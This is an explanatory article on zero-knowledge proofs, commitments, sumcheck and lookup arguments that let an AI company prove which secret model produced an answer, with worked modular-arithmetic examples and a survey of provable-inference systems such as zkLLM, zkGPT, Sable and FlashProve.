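# Zero-knowledge proofs and secure computation for verifying AI models without revealing them

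## The problem of verifying a model that must stay secret

The verification of secret AI models is a branch of applied cryptography that studies how a model's owner can convince someone else that a claim about the model is true while keeping the model private. The claim may be about which model produced an answer, how well a model scores on a test, or what data it was trained on. The main tool is the zero-knowledge proof, which Vadhan (2007) defines in *The Complexity of Zero Knowledge* as a protocol by which one party convinces another that an assertion is true without revealing anything else. Two related techniques, secure multi-party computation and homomorphic encryption, allow computation on data that some participants cannot see.

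Suppose a company sells access to a language model over the internet but will not release the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. An outside laboratory tested one of the company's models and found that it refuses to help with dangerous requests. The company tells its customers that this is the model now answering them, but a customer who sends a question gets back only text. In *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), Anthropic explains that a routing service may have swapped in another model to save money, or an attacker may have tampered with the output. The quality of the answer does not reliably reveal either. Pogorelec (2026) notes in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that an outside evaluator also cannot confirm that the model it tested is the one customers get.

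### What the company is hiding

A language model is a very long calculation. Software first splits the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and replaces each token with a number from a fixed list. The calculation then passes these numbers through many layers of multiplication and addition, and the multipliers it uses are called weights. Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights Meta has published, has about 400 billion of them but uses only about 17 billion for any one token.

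Each run of the calculation from input to output, called a forward pass, produces a score for every token on the list. The software picks one token, usually with some randomness that favours high scores, appends it to the text and runs the calculation again, so an answer of 300 tokens takes roughly 300 forward passes.

The weights start as random numbers, which training adjusts. In one training step, a computer runs the model on a batch of example text and uses a formula called the loss to measure how badly the model predicted each next token. It then works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and nudges the weight in the direction that lowers it. In symbols, θ becomes θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is all the weights, L is the loss and η sets the size of the nudge. Training a large model repeats this step a great many times on hardware that only a few organisations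 can afford, whereas copying the finished file takes hours.

### Publishing the weights, or taking the company's word

If the company published the weights, anyone with the right hardware could repeat the safety test and recompute answers. But a competitor could also run the model without having paid to train it. Anyone could train the model further on examples of complying with dangerous requests, until it lost the refusals that the laboratory measured and the customer wants to verify. The company would also lose bargaining power. A firm negotiating a licence, or a government negotiating limits on AI with a rival, has little left to trade once the other side has the weights, and cannot take them back. Showing the weights to one trusted auditor reduces all these risks, but it creates another copy that someone can steal.

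The alternative is to trust the company. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists reasons a provider might secretly substitute a different model. Smaller models cost less to run, as do quantised ones, whose weights are rounded to fewer digits, and a provider under heavy load may send requests to whatever is available. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of such substitution among "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that claim to pass requests on to well-known models. Of 24 endpoints tested (each a model as sold by one reseller) from three such services, 45.83% failed a check that identifies a model by the style of its replies. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. Style checks are probabilistic, and anonymous resellers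 have less reputation to lose than a large laboratory, so the figures are weak evidence of how often developers themselves substitute models. They do show what can happen when buyers cannot check a seller's claims. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future* that voluntary commitments by AI companies are a start, but that security needs enforceable standards and independent oversight.

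A customer can sometimes catch a substitution by studying the answers. Classifiers in earlier work told the text of unrelated models apart with about 98% accuracy. But when Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the text of four models from that of their quantised versions, accuracy stayed around 50%, no better than chance. Asking the model its name also fails, because the provider can instruct it to give a false one. A provider that recognises standard test questions can send those to the genuine model and everything else to the cheap one.

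Better statistics help, but they can require access to the model's weights. TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026) describes an audit that measures how surprising each reply would be if the claimed model had written it, and counts the replies that stand out. In 13 of 16 experimental settings, an audit of 200 requests had at least a 69% chance of catching a provider that swapped one answer in ten. In one of the other three, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, it caught nothing. The auditor needs the weights because it must run the claimed model on its own machine to measure surprise, so a customer of the company in the example could not use this method.

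In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) name two conflicting demands. The customer wants computational integrity, an assurance that the company ran the program it named, while the company wants confidentiality for the program's internals.

### Statement, witness and commitment

Cryptographers call the party that holds the secret and makes the claim the prover, and the party that checks the claim the verifier. In the example the company is the prover and the customer is the verifier, though the laboratory or a regulator could stand in the customer's place. The statement is the public claim, in a form precise enough for a computer to check. The witness is the set of secret values that make it true. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, write a simple statement about a model as

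f_θ(x) − ŷ = 0,

where f_θ(x) is the output of a model with weights θ on the prompt x, and ŷ is the answer that the customer received. The prompt and the answer are public, and the weights are the witness.

Proving that some set of weights produces a given answer from a given prompt establishes very little, because such weights exist for any prompt and answer. For example, a network can be built to give that answer to every prompt. The customer needs to know that the company used one particular set of weights, which it chose beforehand and cannot now change. To make this possible, the company publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the weights without revealing them.

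The simplest commitment uses a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a string of, say, 256 bits. Changing a single weight gives a completely different string, and for a good hash function nobody has a practical way to find two files that give the same string. Once the company publishes the hash of its weights, it cannot pass off other weights as the originals.

A bare hash does not hide its content, however. Anyone can compute it, so anyone can test a guess. A customer who suspects that the company is reselling Llama 4 Maverick could hash Meta's published file and compare. Secrets with few possible values fare worse. If a company committed to a test score between 0 and 100 by hashing the number, an outsider would find it after hashing at most 101 candidates. The company therefore draws a random string r of 256 bits and publishes

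c = H(θ, r),

where H is the hash function. To test a guess about θ, the outsider must now guess r as well, out of 2²⁵⁶ possibilities. A fresh r also makes two commitments to the same weights look unrelated, so a new c does not show whether the company has changed its model.

In the running case, the full statement to prove is that the company knows weights θ and a random string r such that H(θ, r) = c and f_θ(x) = ŷ. The commitment c, the prompt x and the answer ŷ are public, while θ and r are the witness. If the software picks tokens at random, the statement must also fix the random numbers it used. The company publishes c before the safety test and proves that the test answers came from the weights behind c. Later it proves the same about each answer it sends to a customer. Because c is the same both times, the customer can connect the answer they receive to the test result.

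A crude way to prove the statement would be to open the commitment by revealing θ and r. Anyone could then recompute the hash and the answer, but the model would no longer be secret.

### Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge

A zero-knowledge proof replaces the opening and must meet three conditions. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) formalized them.

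Completeness means that an honest prover succeeds. If the company ran the committed weights on the customer's prompt, its proof passes the customer's check except with negligible probability, meaning a probability that shrinks faster than 1/nᵏ for every k as the length n of the statement grows.

Soundness means that a dishonest prover, such as a company that answered with a cheaper model, has only a negligible probability of passing the check, whatever strategy it tries. The customer needs to trust only that its own coin tosses are random, and does not need to trust the company's software or even know what it is.

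Ordinary soundness is too weak for commitments. A hash reduces a huge file to 256 bits, so other files with the same hash certainly exist, even though nobody can find them. A proof that suitable weights merely exist would therefore tell the customer almost nothing. Designers instead require knowledge soundness, which means that a prover that can convince the verifier must have the witness.

Zero knowledge means that the customer learns nothing from the proof except that the statement is true. The definition requires that the customer, as verifier, could have generated everything it sees during the proof by itself, in reasonable time and with almost the same probabilities as in the real exchange, knowing only that the statement is true. The customer therefore cannot extract the model's weights from the proof. This guarantee covers only the proof, and the company's answers still carry some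 information about the model.

It is not obvious that any proof could satisfy all three conditions, and Goldwasser and colleagues work through a small example from number theory. A number y is a square modulo x if the square of some whole number leaves the remainder y when divided by x. Leaving aside numbers that share a factor with 15, the squares modulo 15 are 1 and 4, so 2 is not a square. Suppose the prover claims that y is not a square. The verifier picks a random whole number z, secretly tosses a coin, and sends the remainder of z² for heads or of y·z² for tails. The prover must then say whether the coin landed heads or tails. With x = 15 and y = 2, heads produces 1 or 4 and tails produces 2 or 8, so a prover that can recognise squares is always right. If the claim is false, say with y = 4, both heads and tails produce 1 or 4 with equal odds, so the prover can only guess. The probability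 that a lying prover guesses correctly in all of 20 rounds is 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million.

An honest verifier learns nothing from the replies, since it already knew how each coin fell. But a dishonest verifier can use them to learn whether a number of its choice is a square modulo x. It has no practical way to work this out itself, because x has several hundred digits and it doesn't know the factors. It sends the number, say 42, in place of a proper challenge, and the prover's reply reveals the answer. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore did not accept the simple version as zero-knowledge, and they built a more elaborate protocol that blocks this trick. A customer of the AI company might also choose its messages to extract the weights, and the definition requires the proof to withstand that too.

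### Four kinds of claim

The company's promise combines several facts, and people who deal with AI developers want to know others besides. They fall into four kinds.

A proof of inference shows that a committed model produced a given output from a given input, so it can verify a claim about an output, such as "this model wrote this answer". Verifying a claim about a property of the model, such as "this model refuses nearly all the dangerous requests in the test", requires a zero-knowledge proof that the score was computed correctly from the committed weights and the agreed test. A customer of the company needs both proofs, because an excellent score is of little use if a different model answers the customer's requests.

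The company might also make claims about the model's history, such as that it trained the model only on licensed books or stopped after a certain number of steps. It can support such claims with a proof of training, which shows that the committed weights result from a stated procedure on committed data. According to a report on the *AViD Workshop 2026*, teams at the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab discussed proving a narrower claim about how much computation a training run used.

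Sometimes the verifier has a secret too. The laboratory may want to keep its test questions from the company, so that the company cannot train a model to pass them, while the company still refuses to show its weights. Secure multi-party computation (MPC) lets them exchange messages to compute a result from both secrets, with each learning only that result. Homomorphic encryption lets the company run its model on questions that stay encrypted throughout. Both techniques protect inputs, but protecting an input does not show that it is the right one. Peng and colleagues rate the verification that MPC offers as "limited" and that of homomorphic encryption as "none". Without further proof, the laboratory could not be sure that the company had used the model it serves to customers.

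### Where the ideas come from

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced zero knowledge in 1985 in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, using examples about squares and non-squares. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson then showed in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* that, if secure encryption exists, every statement in the class NP has a zero-knowledge proof. NP contains the statements whose truth a computer can check quickly once it has the witness. The company's statement is in NP because anyone who had θ and r could recompute the hash and the answer. So a solution to the running case existed in principle before 1990, but it required too much computation to be practical for a calculation with billions of multiplications.

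Secure computation is slightly older than zero-knowledge proofs. In 1982 Andrew Yao asked how two millionaires could find out which of them is richer without revealing their wealth, and gave protocols for doing it. By 1987 Yao, and separately Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, had methods for computing any function of several parties' secret inputs.

Researchers applied zero-knowledge proofs and secure computation to neural networks much later. In 2016, CryptoNets, a system from Microsoft Research, ran a small network on encrypted images of handwritten digits. A year later, SafetyNets, by Zahra Ghodsi, Tianyu Gu and Siddharth Garg, let a cloud server prove to a client that it had run the client's network correctly. The client knew the weights, so the proof didn't need to hide them. Proofs that hid the weights followed around 2020, for networks that classify small images. In November 2026, Anthropic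 and its academic partners released FlashProve, a prototype that generates proofs for answers from Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights.

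## How a neural network's computation becomes a short proof

The company's claim that its committed weights produced a given answer covers billions of multiplications and additions. A customer would need the weights and the company's hardware to check each operation. Proof systems avoid this by treating the numbers inside the model as values of polynomials. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, so a customer who compares them at one random point will almost certainly detect any difference.

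### Weights as whole numbers modulo a prime

These systems calculate modulo a prime p, keeping only the remainder after division by p. Modulo 97, the number 166 becomes 69 and −35 becomes 62. Division is also possible. For example, multiplying by 49 has the same effect as halving, because 2 × 49 = 98 leaves the remainder 1. Results never exceed p − 1 and never need rounding. The numbers modulo p form a finite field. In a field, a nonzero polynomial of degree d equals zero at no more than d points, so two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than 2 of the 97 points modulo 97.

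A model's weights are fractions such as −0.352, so the company must first quantise them, which here means rounding them to integers. It picks a scale s and replaces each weight w with the integer nearest to w/s. In the basic method that Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026) describe in *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, the scale for b-bit integers is

s = max|w| / (2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1).

If the largest weight in a matrix is 1.27 and b is 8, then s = 1.27/127 = 0.01. The weight −0.352 becomes −35, which a proof modulo 97 would store as 62. The activations, which are the numbers passed from one layer to the next, must be converted to integers in the same way.

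Multiplying two scaled integers also multiplies their scales, so the company has to return each product to a standard scale. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues) does this by multiplying the product by a fraction C₁/C₂ that approximates the change of scale, then rounding the result. Rounding is neither an addition nor a multiplication, so it needs a separate kind of proof.

### Sumcheck for a matrix product

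Most of the work in a forward pass is matrix multiplication. Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan invented a protocol called sumcheck, which can verify a product without redoing the multiplication. *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (Thaler, 2013) gives an efficient version for matrices.

Let A be the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B be the matrix with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). In a neural network, A could hold the activations that enter a layer and B the layer's weights. All the arithmetic below is modulo 97, though it is easier to follow if you take the remainders last.

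The rows and columns of C are numbered 0 and 1. The customer will test C at a point outside the table, so the table is extended in a straight line. Row r is (1 − r) times row 0 plus r times row 1, and columns work the same way. Cryptographers call the resulting polynomial the multilinear extension of C and write it C̃. In this example, the customer randomly picks row 3 and column 5. Row 3 of C is −2 × (19, 22) + 3 × (43, 50) = (91, 106). The value at column 5 of that row is −4 × 91 + 5 × 106 = 166, which is 69 modulo 97. The company now has to show that this value comes from multiplying A by B.

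Row 3 of A is (7, 8), or 7 + x for x = 0 and x = 1. Column 5 of B is (10, 12), or 10 + 2x. As in any matrix product, the row times the column gives the entry: 7 × 10 + 8 × 12 = 166. The claim about C is therefore a claim about a sum, g(0) + g(1), where

g(x) = (7 + x)(10 + 2x) = 70 + 24x + 2x².

The company sends the coefficients 70, 24 and 2. The customer checks that g(0) + g(1) = 70 + 96 = 166, which is 69 modulo 97, as required. But the company could have invented a polynomial with the right total, so the customer picks another random number, say x = 4. If g is genuine, g(4) = 198 must equal Ã(3, 4) × B̃(4, 5), which is 11 × 18. The customer now has to check only one value of Ã and one of B̃ instead of a matrix product.

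Suppose the company cheats by changing the last entry of C from 50 to 51. The customer then calculates C̃(3, 5) as 181, which is 84 modulo 97. The true g adds up to 69, so the company must send a different polynomial, such as 70 + 39x + 2x², which does add up to 84. At x = 4 this false polynomial gives 258, or 64 modulo 97, but 11 × 18 is 4 modulo 97, so the customer rejects. The false polynomial differs from the true one by 15x, which is zero only at x = 0. Another false polynomial could match the true one at two points, but no more, because both have degree 2, so the company passes this step with probability at most 2/97.

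For larger matrices, the protocol writes each row and column number in binary and gives every binary digit its own variable. An n × n matrix, padded with zeros until n is a power of two, has log₂ n variables for its rows and as many for its columns. The extension of any table f is

f̃(r) = Σₓ f(x) · Πⱼ (rⱼxⱼ + (1 − rⱼ)(1 − xⱼ)),

where x runs over all strings of zeros and ones. The formula for a matrix product is

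C̃(r, c) = Σₖ Ã(r, k) · B̃(k, c),

where k runs over the n strings of log₂ n binary digits. The sumcheck now takes log₂ n rounds. In round j, the prover adds up the terms over all later variables and sends the result as a polynomial gⱼ in one variable. The verifier checks that gⱼ(0) + gⱼ(1) equals the value left over from the round before, then replaces the variable with a random number. Each round halves the number of terms in the sum. For n = 4,096 there are 12 rounds, and the prover sends three numbers in each.

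The verifier can miss an error in two ways. A wrong C may agree with the right one at the random point, which has probability at most 2 log₂ n/|F|, where |F| is the number of values from which the verifier draws its challenges. A false claim may also pass one of the sumcheck rounds, which adds at most another 2 log₂ n/|F|. For n = 4,096, the total is at most 48/|F|. With the prime 2⁶¹ − 1 that Thaler used in experiments, this bound is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. Newer systems often use primes of only 31 bits because computers handle them faster, but the bound would then be about one in 45 million. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a proof system for language models, therefore draws the challenges from a larger field of about 2¹²⁴ elements built on top of the small one.

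Checking a matrix product takes far fewer operations than computing it. The ordinary method computes n² entries, each a sum of n products, for a total of 69 billion products when n = 4,096. Evaluating the extension of a matrix at one point takes only a few operations for each of its 17 million entries. The prover's extra work is also proportional to n², because it only has to collapse A to one row and B to one column. In Thaler's experiment with n = 2,048, the multiplication took 18.23 seconds, the proof added 0.13 seconds and the check took 2.89 seconds. The program multiplied in the simplest way on one processor core, so a modern library would narrow the gap, though it would still widen as n grows.

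An older test by Freivalds, in which the verifier picks a random vector v and compares A(Bv) with Cv, takes equally little computation. But the verifier must see all of C, so in a network with many layers the company would have to send every intermediate matrix. With sumcheck, the verifier needs only one value of each matrix.

### Polynomial commitments

At the end of the example, the customer needs to know that Ã(3, 4) = 11 and B̃(4, 5) = 18. Anyone with the matrices could compute both, but B contains the secret weights. A polynomial commitment fixes the whole table in a short string and lets the company prove the value of the table's extension at any one point. The hash commitment described earlier is also short, but the company would have to reveal all of B to open it. The company computes the polynomial commitment to its weights once and reuses it in every proof.

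One family of polynomial commitments works by folding a list in half until one number remains, which is the value of the list's extension at the chosen point. For example, B can be written as the list 5, 6, 7, 8. With the column point 5, the first pair becomes −4 × 5 + 5 × 6 = 10 and the second becomes −4 × 7 + 5 × 8 = 12. With the row point 4, these two results combine to give −3 × 10 + 4 × 12 = 18.

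To let the customer check the folding, the company first stretches the list by treating its entries as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluating the polynomial at twice as many points as there are entries. It hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, until a single hash remains as the commitment. Later it can reveal any entry of the stretched list with the few hashes that link it to the commitment. The company commits to each folded version in the same way, and the customer requests entries at random positions and checks that each folded entry follows from entries in the previous version. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at fewer than half of the points, so changing even one weight changes more than half of the stretched list, and a moderate number of random checks will expose the change. Solberg's system checks 153 random positions. The folds need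 fresh random numbers, so before folding, one more sumcheck moves the claim from the point (4, 5) to a new random point.

Pedersen commitments, which Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023) use in *zkDL*, rely on algebra instead. The company takes public elements g₁, …, gₙ and h of a mathematical group, and commits to the numbers S₁, …, Sₙ by computing

hʳ · g₁^S₁ · … · gₙ^Sₙ,

where r is random and hides the contents. Multiplying two such commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their contents. The value of an extension at a point is a weighted sum of the table's entries, and the customer knows the weighting, so the company can prove the value without showing any entry. This takes large primes and slow operations, whereas hashing also works with small primes.

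These techniques are not automatically zero-knowledge. ZKProof (2020), a group that promotes standards for these proofs, points out that sumcheck alone is not. In the example, a customer who knew that row 3 of A is 7 + x could divide 70 + 24x + 2x² by it to get 10 + 2x, a combination of the secret columns of B. To prevent this, the company usually commits to a random polynomial in advance and mixes it into its messages. Sun and colleagues note that such versions of sumcheck add negligible overhead for large computations. Hash-based commitments also need masking, because they reveal entries of the stretched list. Solberg left masking out of Sable and calculates that a customer could recover every weight from about 19,000 proofs.

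According to *Sum-check Is All You Need* (Thaler, 2025), most of the prover's work is committing to data and proving that the data are well-formed. Designers therefore have the prover commit to as few numbers as possible. The prover often does not need to commit to the output of a matrix product, because sumcheck expresses any value of that output in terms of the two inputs.

### Lookup arguments for the remaining functions

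Between matrix products, a language model applies functions that cannot be written directly as additions and multiplications. Softmax takes the exponential of each score in a list and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive numbers that add up to one. Activation functions such as GeLU and SiLU apply a fixed curve to each number. Normalisation divides a list of numbers by a measure of their typical size, which involves a square root.

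For division and square roots, Qu and colleagues let the prover supply the result and prove a simple relation that only the right result satisfies. To show that 100 divided by 7 is 14, rounded down, the prover supplies the quotient 14 and the remainder 2, then proves that 100 = 7 × 14 + 2 and that the remainder lies between 0 and 6. To show that s is the square root of y, rounded down, the prover proves that y − s² lies between 0 and 2s. The same method handles rounding after a change of scale.

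Exponentials have no such shortcut, so the company and the customer agree on a public table of inputs and outputs, and the company proves that every pair it used appears in the table. It can prove that a remainder lies between 0 and 6 the same way, using a table of those seven numbers. A lookup argument proves many such claims at once without revealing which rows the company used.

The version called LogUp comes from Haböck, in *Multivariate lookups based on logarithmic derivatives*. Suppose the company used the values a₁, …, a_N and the table contains t₁, …, t_M. Every value appears in the table exactly when there are numbers m₁, …, m_M for which

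Σᵢ 1/(X − aᵢ) = Σⱼ mⱼ/(X − tⱼ)

holds as an identity in X. An honest company sets mⱼ to the number of times it used the entry tⱼ. With the table 0, 1, 2, 3 and the values 2, 3, 2, the identity is

1/(X − 2) + 1/(X − 3) + 1/(X − 2) = 2/(X − 2) + 1/(X − 3).

If the company had used the value 5, the left side would contain the term 1/(X − 5), which no choice of the mⱼ could produce on the right.

The company commits to the values and to the mⱼ, and only then does the customer pick a random X at which to compare the two sides. A company that knew X in advance could choose the mⱼ to make the sides match. To prove the comparison, it adds the fractions in pairs by the school rule

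n₀/q₀ + n₁/q₁ = (n₀q₁ + n₁q₀)/(q₀q₁),

which uses only additions and multiplications, so sumcheck can handle it. For a table of input–output pairs, the customer picks a random β and the company treats each pair (u, v) as the single number u + βv.

Solberg combines these tools to handle softmax. The company takes the largest score M in a row and, for each score a, looks up M − a in a table of scaled exponentials. The table has no negative inputs, so the lookup fails if M is smaller than any score, and a separate check shows that M is one of the scores. The company then adds the results and looks up the reciprocal of the total in another table. SiLU needs one lookup per number. Normalisation needs a sumcheck for the sum of squares, a lookup for the inverse square root, and further lookups for the rounding.

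LogUp is safe only if the number of lookups is smaller than p. If a company used the same forbidden value a exactly p times, the terms would sum to p/(X − a), which is zero modulo p, and the forbidden value would vanish from the identity. Passing 16,384 tokens through a model with 32 billion weights takes about 700 billion lookups, far more than a 31-bit prime of about 2 billion, so Solberg splits the lookups into batches of about a billion.

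### From the answer back to the prompt

A proof for the whole network chains together proofs of single layers, starting from the last. In the example, the customer still had to verify that Ã(3, 4) = 11. Suppose that A is the output of an earlier layer, A = PW, where P comes from the customer's prompt and has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), and W holds secret weights and has the rows (1, 2) and (2, 2). Row 3 of P̃ is (1, 3) and column 4 of W̃ is (5, 2), so Ã(3, 4) = 1 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 11. A second sumcheck with the challenge 6 leaves two values to check, P̃(3, 6) = 13 and W̃(6, 4) = −13, which is 84 modulo 97. The customer computes P̃(3, 6) from the prompt, and the company proves the value of W̃(6, 4) from its commitment, without the customer ever seeing A.

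Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum introduced this way of working backwards for general computations. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies it to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. It reduces a claim about the output of layer ℓ, h_ℓ(u_ℓ) = y_ℓ, to a claim about the layer's input, h_ℓ₋₁(u_ℓ₋₁) = y_ℓ₋₁, and a claim about its weights, θ_ℓ(w_ℓ) = c_ℓ. If the output claim is false, at least one of the new claims is also false, except with tiny probability. A company that sends a false answer must therefore eventually defend a false claim about either the prompt, which the customer can check by computing the value, or the committed weights.

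Transformers often use the same numbers twice, for example when they add a layer's input to its output. This leaves the customer with two claims about the same table, at different points. The company can merge them by sending the polynomial that describes the table along the straight line through both points. The customer then tests this polynomial at a random point on the line.

Generating an answer takes one forward pass per token, but the proof can cover the whole answer in a single pass. Because the scores at each position depend only on the tokens up to that position, the company can run the prompt and the finished answer through the model together and get the same scores. If the model always picks the highest-scoring token, the company proves each choice by showing that the chosen token's score minus every other token's score is not negative.

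### Removing the conversation

In the protocol so far, the customer sends random challenges and the company replies. This is inconvenient, and it convinces only that customer. A regulator who read the messages later could not tell whether the two had agreed on the challenges beforehand.

In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed replacing each challenge with a hash of everything that came before it. In the matrix example, the company would hash the statement, its commitments, the earlier challenges and the coefficients 70, 24 and 2, then derive the next challenge from the result. The company cannot know the challenge before it has fixed the polynomial, and if it changes the polynomial it gets an unrelated challenge. Anyone can repeat the hashing and check the whole exchange, so the proof becomes a single message. Cryptographers call such a proof a zkSNARK if it is also zero-knowledge, short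 and quick to check. Qu and colleagues' zkSNARK for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, is 101 kilobytes.

The Fiat–Shamir transform lets a dishonest company test false polynomials privately before publishing one. If each had a 2 in 97 chance of passing, a customer would catch most attempts, but a company working alone could try about 50 until one hashed to a challenge it passed, and publish only that one. Even if the chance were one in 45 million, the search would take an ordinary computer little time, so systems with 31-bit primes draw challenges from a much larger field. At 48/2¹²⁴ per attempt, a company that computed 2⁶⁰ hashes would succeed with a probability of only about 2⁻⁵⁸. These estimates assume the hash function's outputs are truly random, which no real hash function achieves exactly.

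### Floating-point models and integer proofs

GPUs, the processors that run large models, mostly use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. With three digits, adding 4 to 1,000 twice still gives 1,000, because each sum is rounded down, but adding the two 4s first gives 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. The result of a sum therefore depends on the order of the additions. A GPU splits long sums among many small processors, and Solberg notes that results vary with the program the GPU runs and the number of requests it processes together. A tiny difference can change which token has the highest score, which may change every later token. The same weights and prompt may therefore give different answers on different runs, so there is no exact equation to prove.

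The company could prescribe an order and prove every floating-point operation, but each one involves aligning exponents, rounding and restoring the standard form. In September 2026, Yoon and colleagues compared proving times for one block (a group of layers that the model repeats) of Qwen2.5-14B, a model with about 14 billion weights, processing one token. Proving the block's seven main matrix products took 95.46 seconds with 16-bit integers. With floating-point numbers it would take an estimated 33.87 hours, nearly 1,300 times as long, and about 67 days for all 48 blocks. The researchers got the floating-point figure by proving eight columns of each product and scaling up. They also used different proof software for the two kinds of arithmetic, which may account for part of the gap. Even so, a gap this large explains why nearly all systems for language models prove an integer version of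 the model.

An equation can hold modulo p and still be false for ordinary integers. Suppose the company has to divide 5 by 7 and round down. The correct quotient is 0, with remainder 5. But modulo 97 the company could claim a quotient of 14 and a remainder of 4, because 7 × 14 + 4 = 102, which is 5 modulo 97, and 4 is an acceptable remainder. Sumcheck would never catch this, because the equation it tests is true modulo 97. The proof must also show that the quotient is at most 12. Then 7 times the quotient plus the remainder stays below 97, so an equation that holds modulo 97 also holds for ordinary integers.

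Small primes leave little room for such limits. Solberg points out that a sum of 2¹⁵ products of 8-bit integers can reach 2²⁹, while the prime in Sable, 2,130,706,433, is just under 2³¹. One of Solberg's examples is normalisation, where the prover multiplies small sums of squares by a power of two to bring them into the range of the table of inverse square roots. A sum of 130,050 is too large to need this, but multiplying it by 2¹⁴ gives 2,130,739,200, which is 32,767 modulo the prime. That is a valid table entry, so without a further check a dishonest company could normalise its numbers by the wrong amount. Sable therefore adds a lookup showing that any sum scaled up in this way was below 65,536. Solberg pairs every relation in the system with limits of this kind and proves that they suffice.

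### What quantisation does to accuracy

Yoon and colleagues quantised nine language models and measured their perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Rounding the weights to 8 bits raised it by no more than about 20%. Rounding the activations to 8 bits made it more than ten times as high for most models, and most needed 12 or 14 bits to come close to the original. The tests used one fixed scale for each table of activations, so a few very large values made the rounding coarser for all the others. Sable also multiplies matrices of 8-bit numbers, but it gives each token its own scale and first transforms the data to spread out the large values. With these changes, the perplexity of Qwen2.5-32B rose by only 8.3%.

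Lookup tables can degrade a model more. With tables of 65,536 entries, GPT-2 worked almost as well as before, but Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity rose to about 1,500 times its original value. Yoon and colleagues traced the problem to the inverse square root in normalisation. In one layer, the inputs ranged from 0 to about 65,461, so neighbouring table entries were almost one unit apart, and 66% of the inputs were rounded to zero. A table with 2²⁴ entries for this one function restored the model to nearly its original quality. Solberg keeps small inputs precise with a small table by separating each sum of squares into a power of two and a number of up to 16 bits.

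Extra precision often adds little proving time. For GPT-2 Small, enlarging the tables for two functions from 2⁸ to 2¹⁶ entries left the proving time between 102 and 105 seconds, because most of the work was in other parts of the proof. With 2²⁴ entries, the time rose to about 266 seconds. The number of bits in the weights and activations also made little difference as long as the results stayed below p.

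The integer version is still a different model from the original. Solberg found that the two versions of Qwen2.5-32B agreed on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions, so their long answers will usually differ. A proof about the integer model does not establish what the original would have written. The company in the running example must therefore use the integer model to answer its customers, and the laboratory must run its safety test on that model too.

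## Proving that a committed language model produced an answer

To prove that its integer model produced an answer, the company commits to the weights once, answers its customers as usual and generates the proofs afterwards. Customers then check the proofs on ordinary computers. Anthropic's tests of FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick in November 2026 show roughly how much time and data each step takes.

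### From commitment to check

Committing is slow, but the company does it only once per model. According to 智东西's *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026), a Chinese news report on the system, the prover spent about 39 minutes encoding Maverick's weights and kept 2.15 gigabytes of data for later proofs. Each customer downloads about 6.5 megabytes at the start.

The customer also needs the constants outside the weights, such as scales and lookup tables. Solberg argues that these must come from a public registry and never from the server that answers the request, because a company that supplied its own tables could change what the model computes.

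The company answers each request on its normal servers and stores the prompt and the reply. Later, a separate machine runs both through the integer model in a single pass, records the intermediate values and builds the proof, so the customer doesn't have to wait for it. But a customer may act on a tampered answer before the check fails, and if an attacker has smuggled secrets out in the answers, nobody can take those secrets back.

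To run the check, the customer needs the commitment, the complete prompt, the answer and the proof. The complete prompt includes any system prompt, meaning the instructions that companies usually place before the customer's text. Solberg's system, Sable, requires the company to show these instructions, because a proof about a prompt whose beginning is hidden proves a different statement. A company that wants to keep its system prompt secret would have to make it part of the witness.

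### Systems before FlashProve

Solberg traces the main line of earlier work from zkCNN (2021), which used sumcheck to prove the results of convolutional networks, a type of network that classifies images. ZKML (2024) instead translated whole models into circuits for Halo2, a general-purpose proof system, and searched for an efficient layout. zkLLM (2024) again used sumcheck for the matrix products, with a lookup argument for the other functions and a special protocol for attention, the part of a transformer that relates each token to the earlier ones. It proved an inference by a 13-billion-weight model in under 15 minutes.

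GPT-2 is about a hundred times smaller, and Qu and colleagues used zkGPT to prove its inference in about 22 seconds on a CPU. Both zkLLM and zkGPT use large primes, so any intermediate value fits without special care. But Solberg points out that neither system specifies the exact integer program a company would serve. They approximate functions such as softmax, so a customer cannot tell from the proof alone whether the served model would have picked the same token.

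A single forward pass also produces only part of an answer. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) extended proofs to all the tokens that a model generates from a prompt. How much this matters depends on how long each token takes to prove. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a 2025 preprint by Xie, Lu, Fang, Wang and colleagues that reports a proving time of 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 with 8 billion weights, on one processor core. At that rate, proving a thousand-token answer would take more than 41 hours.

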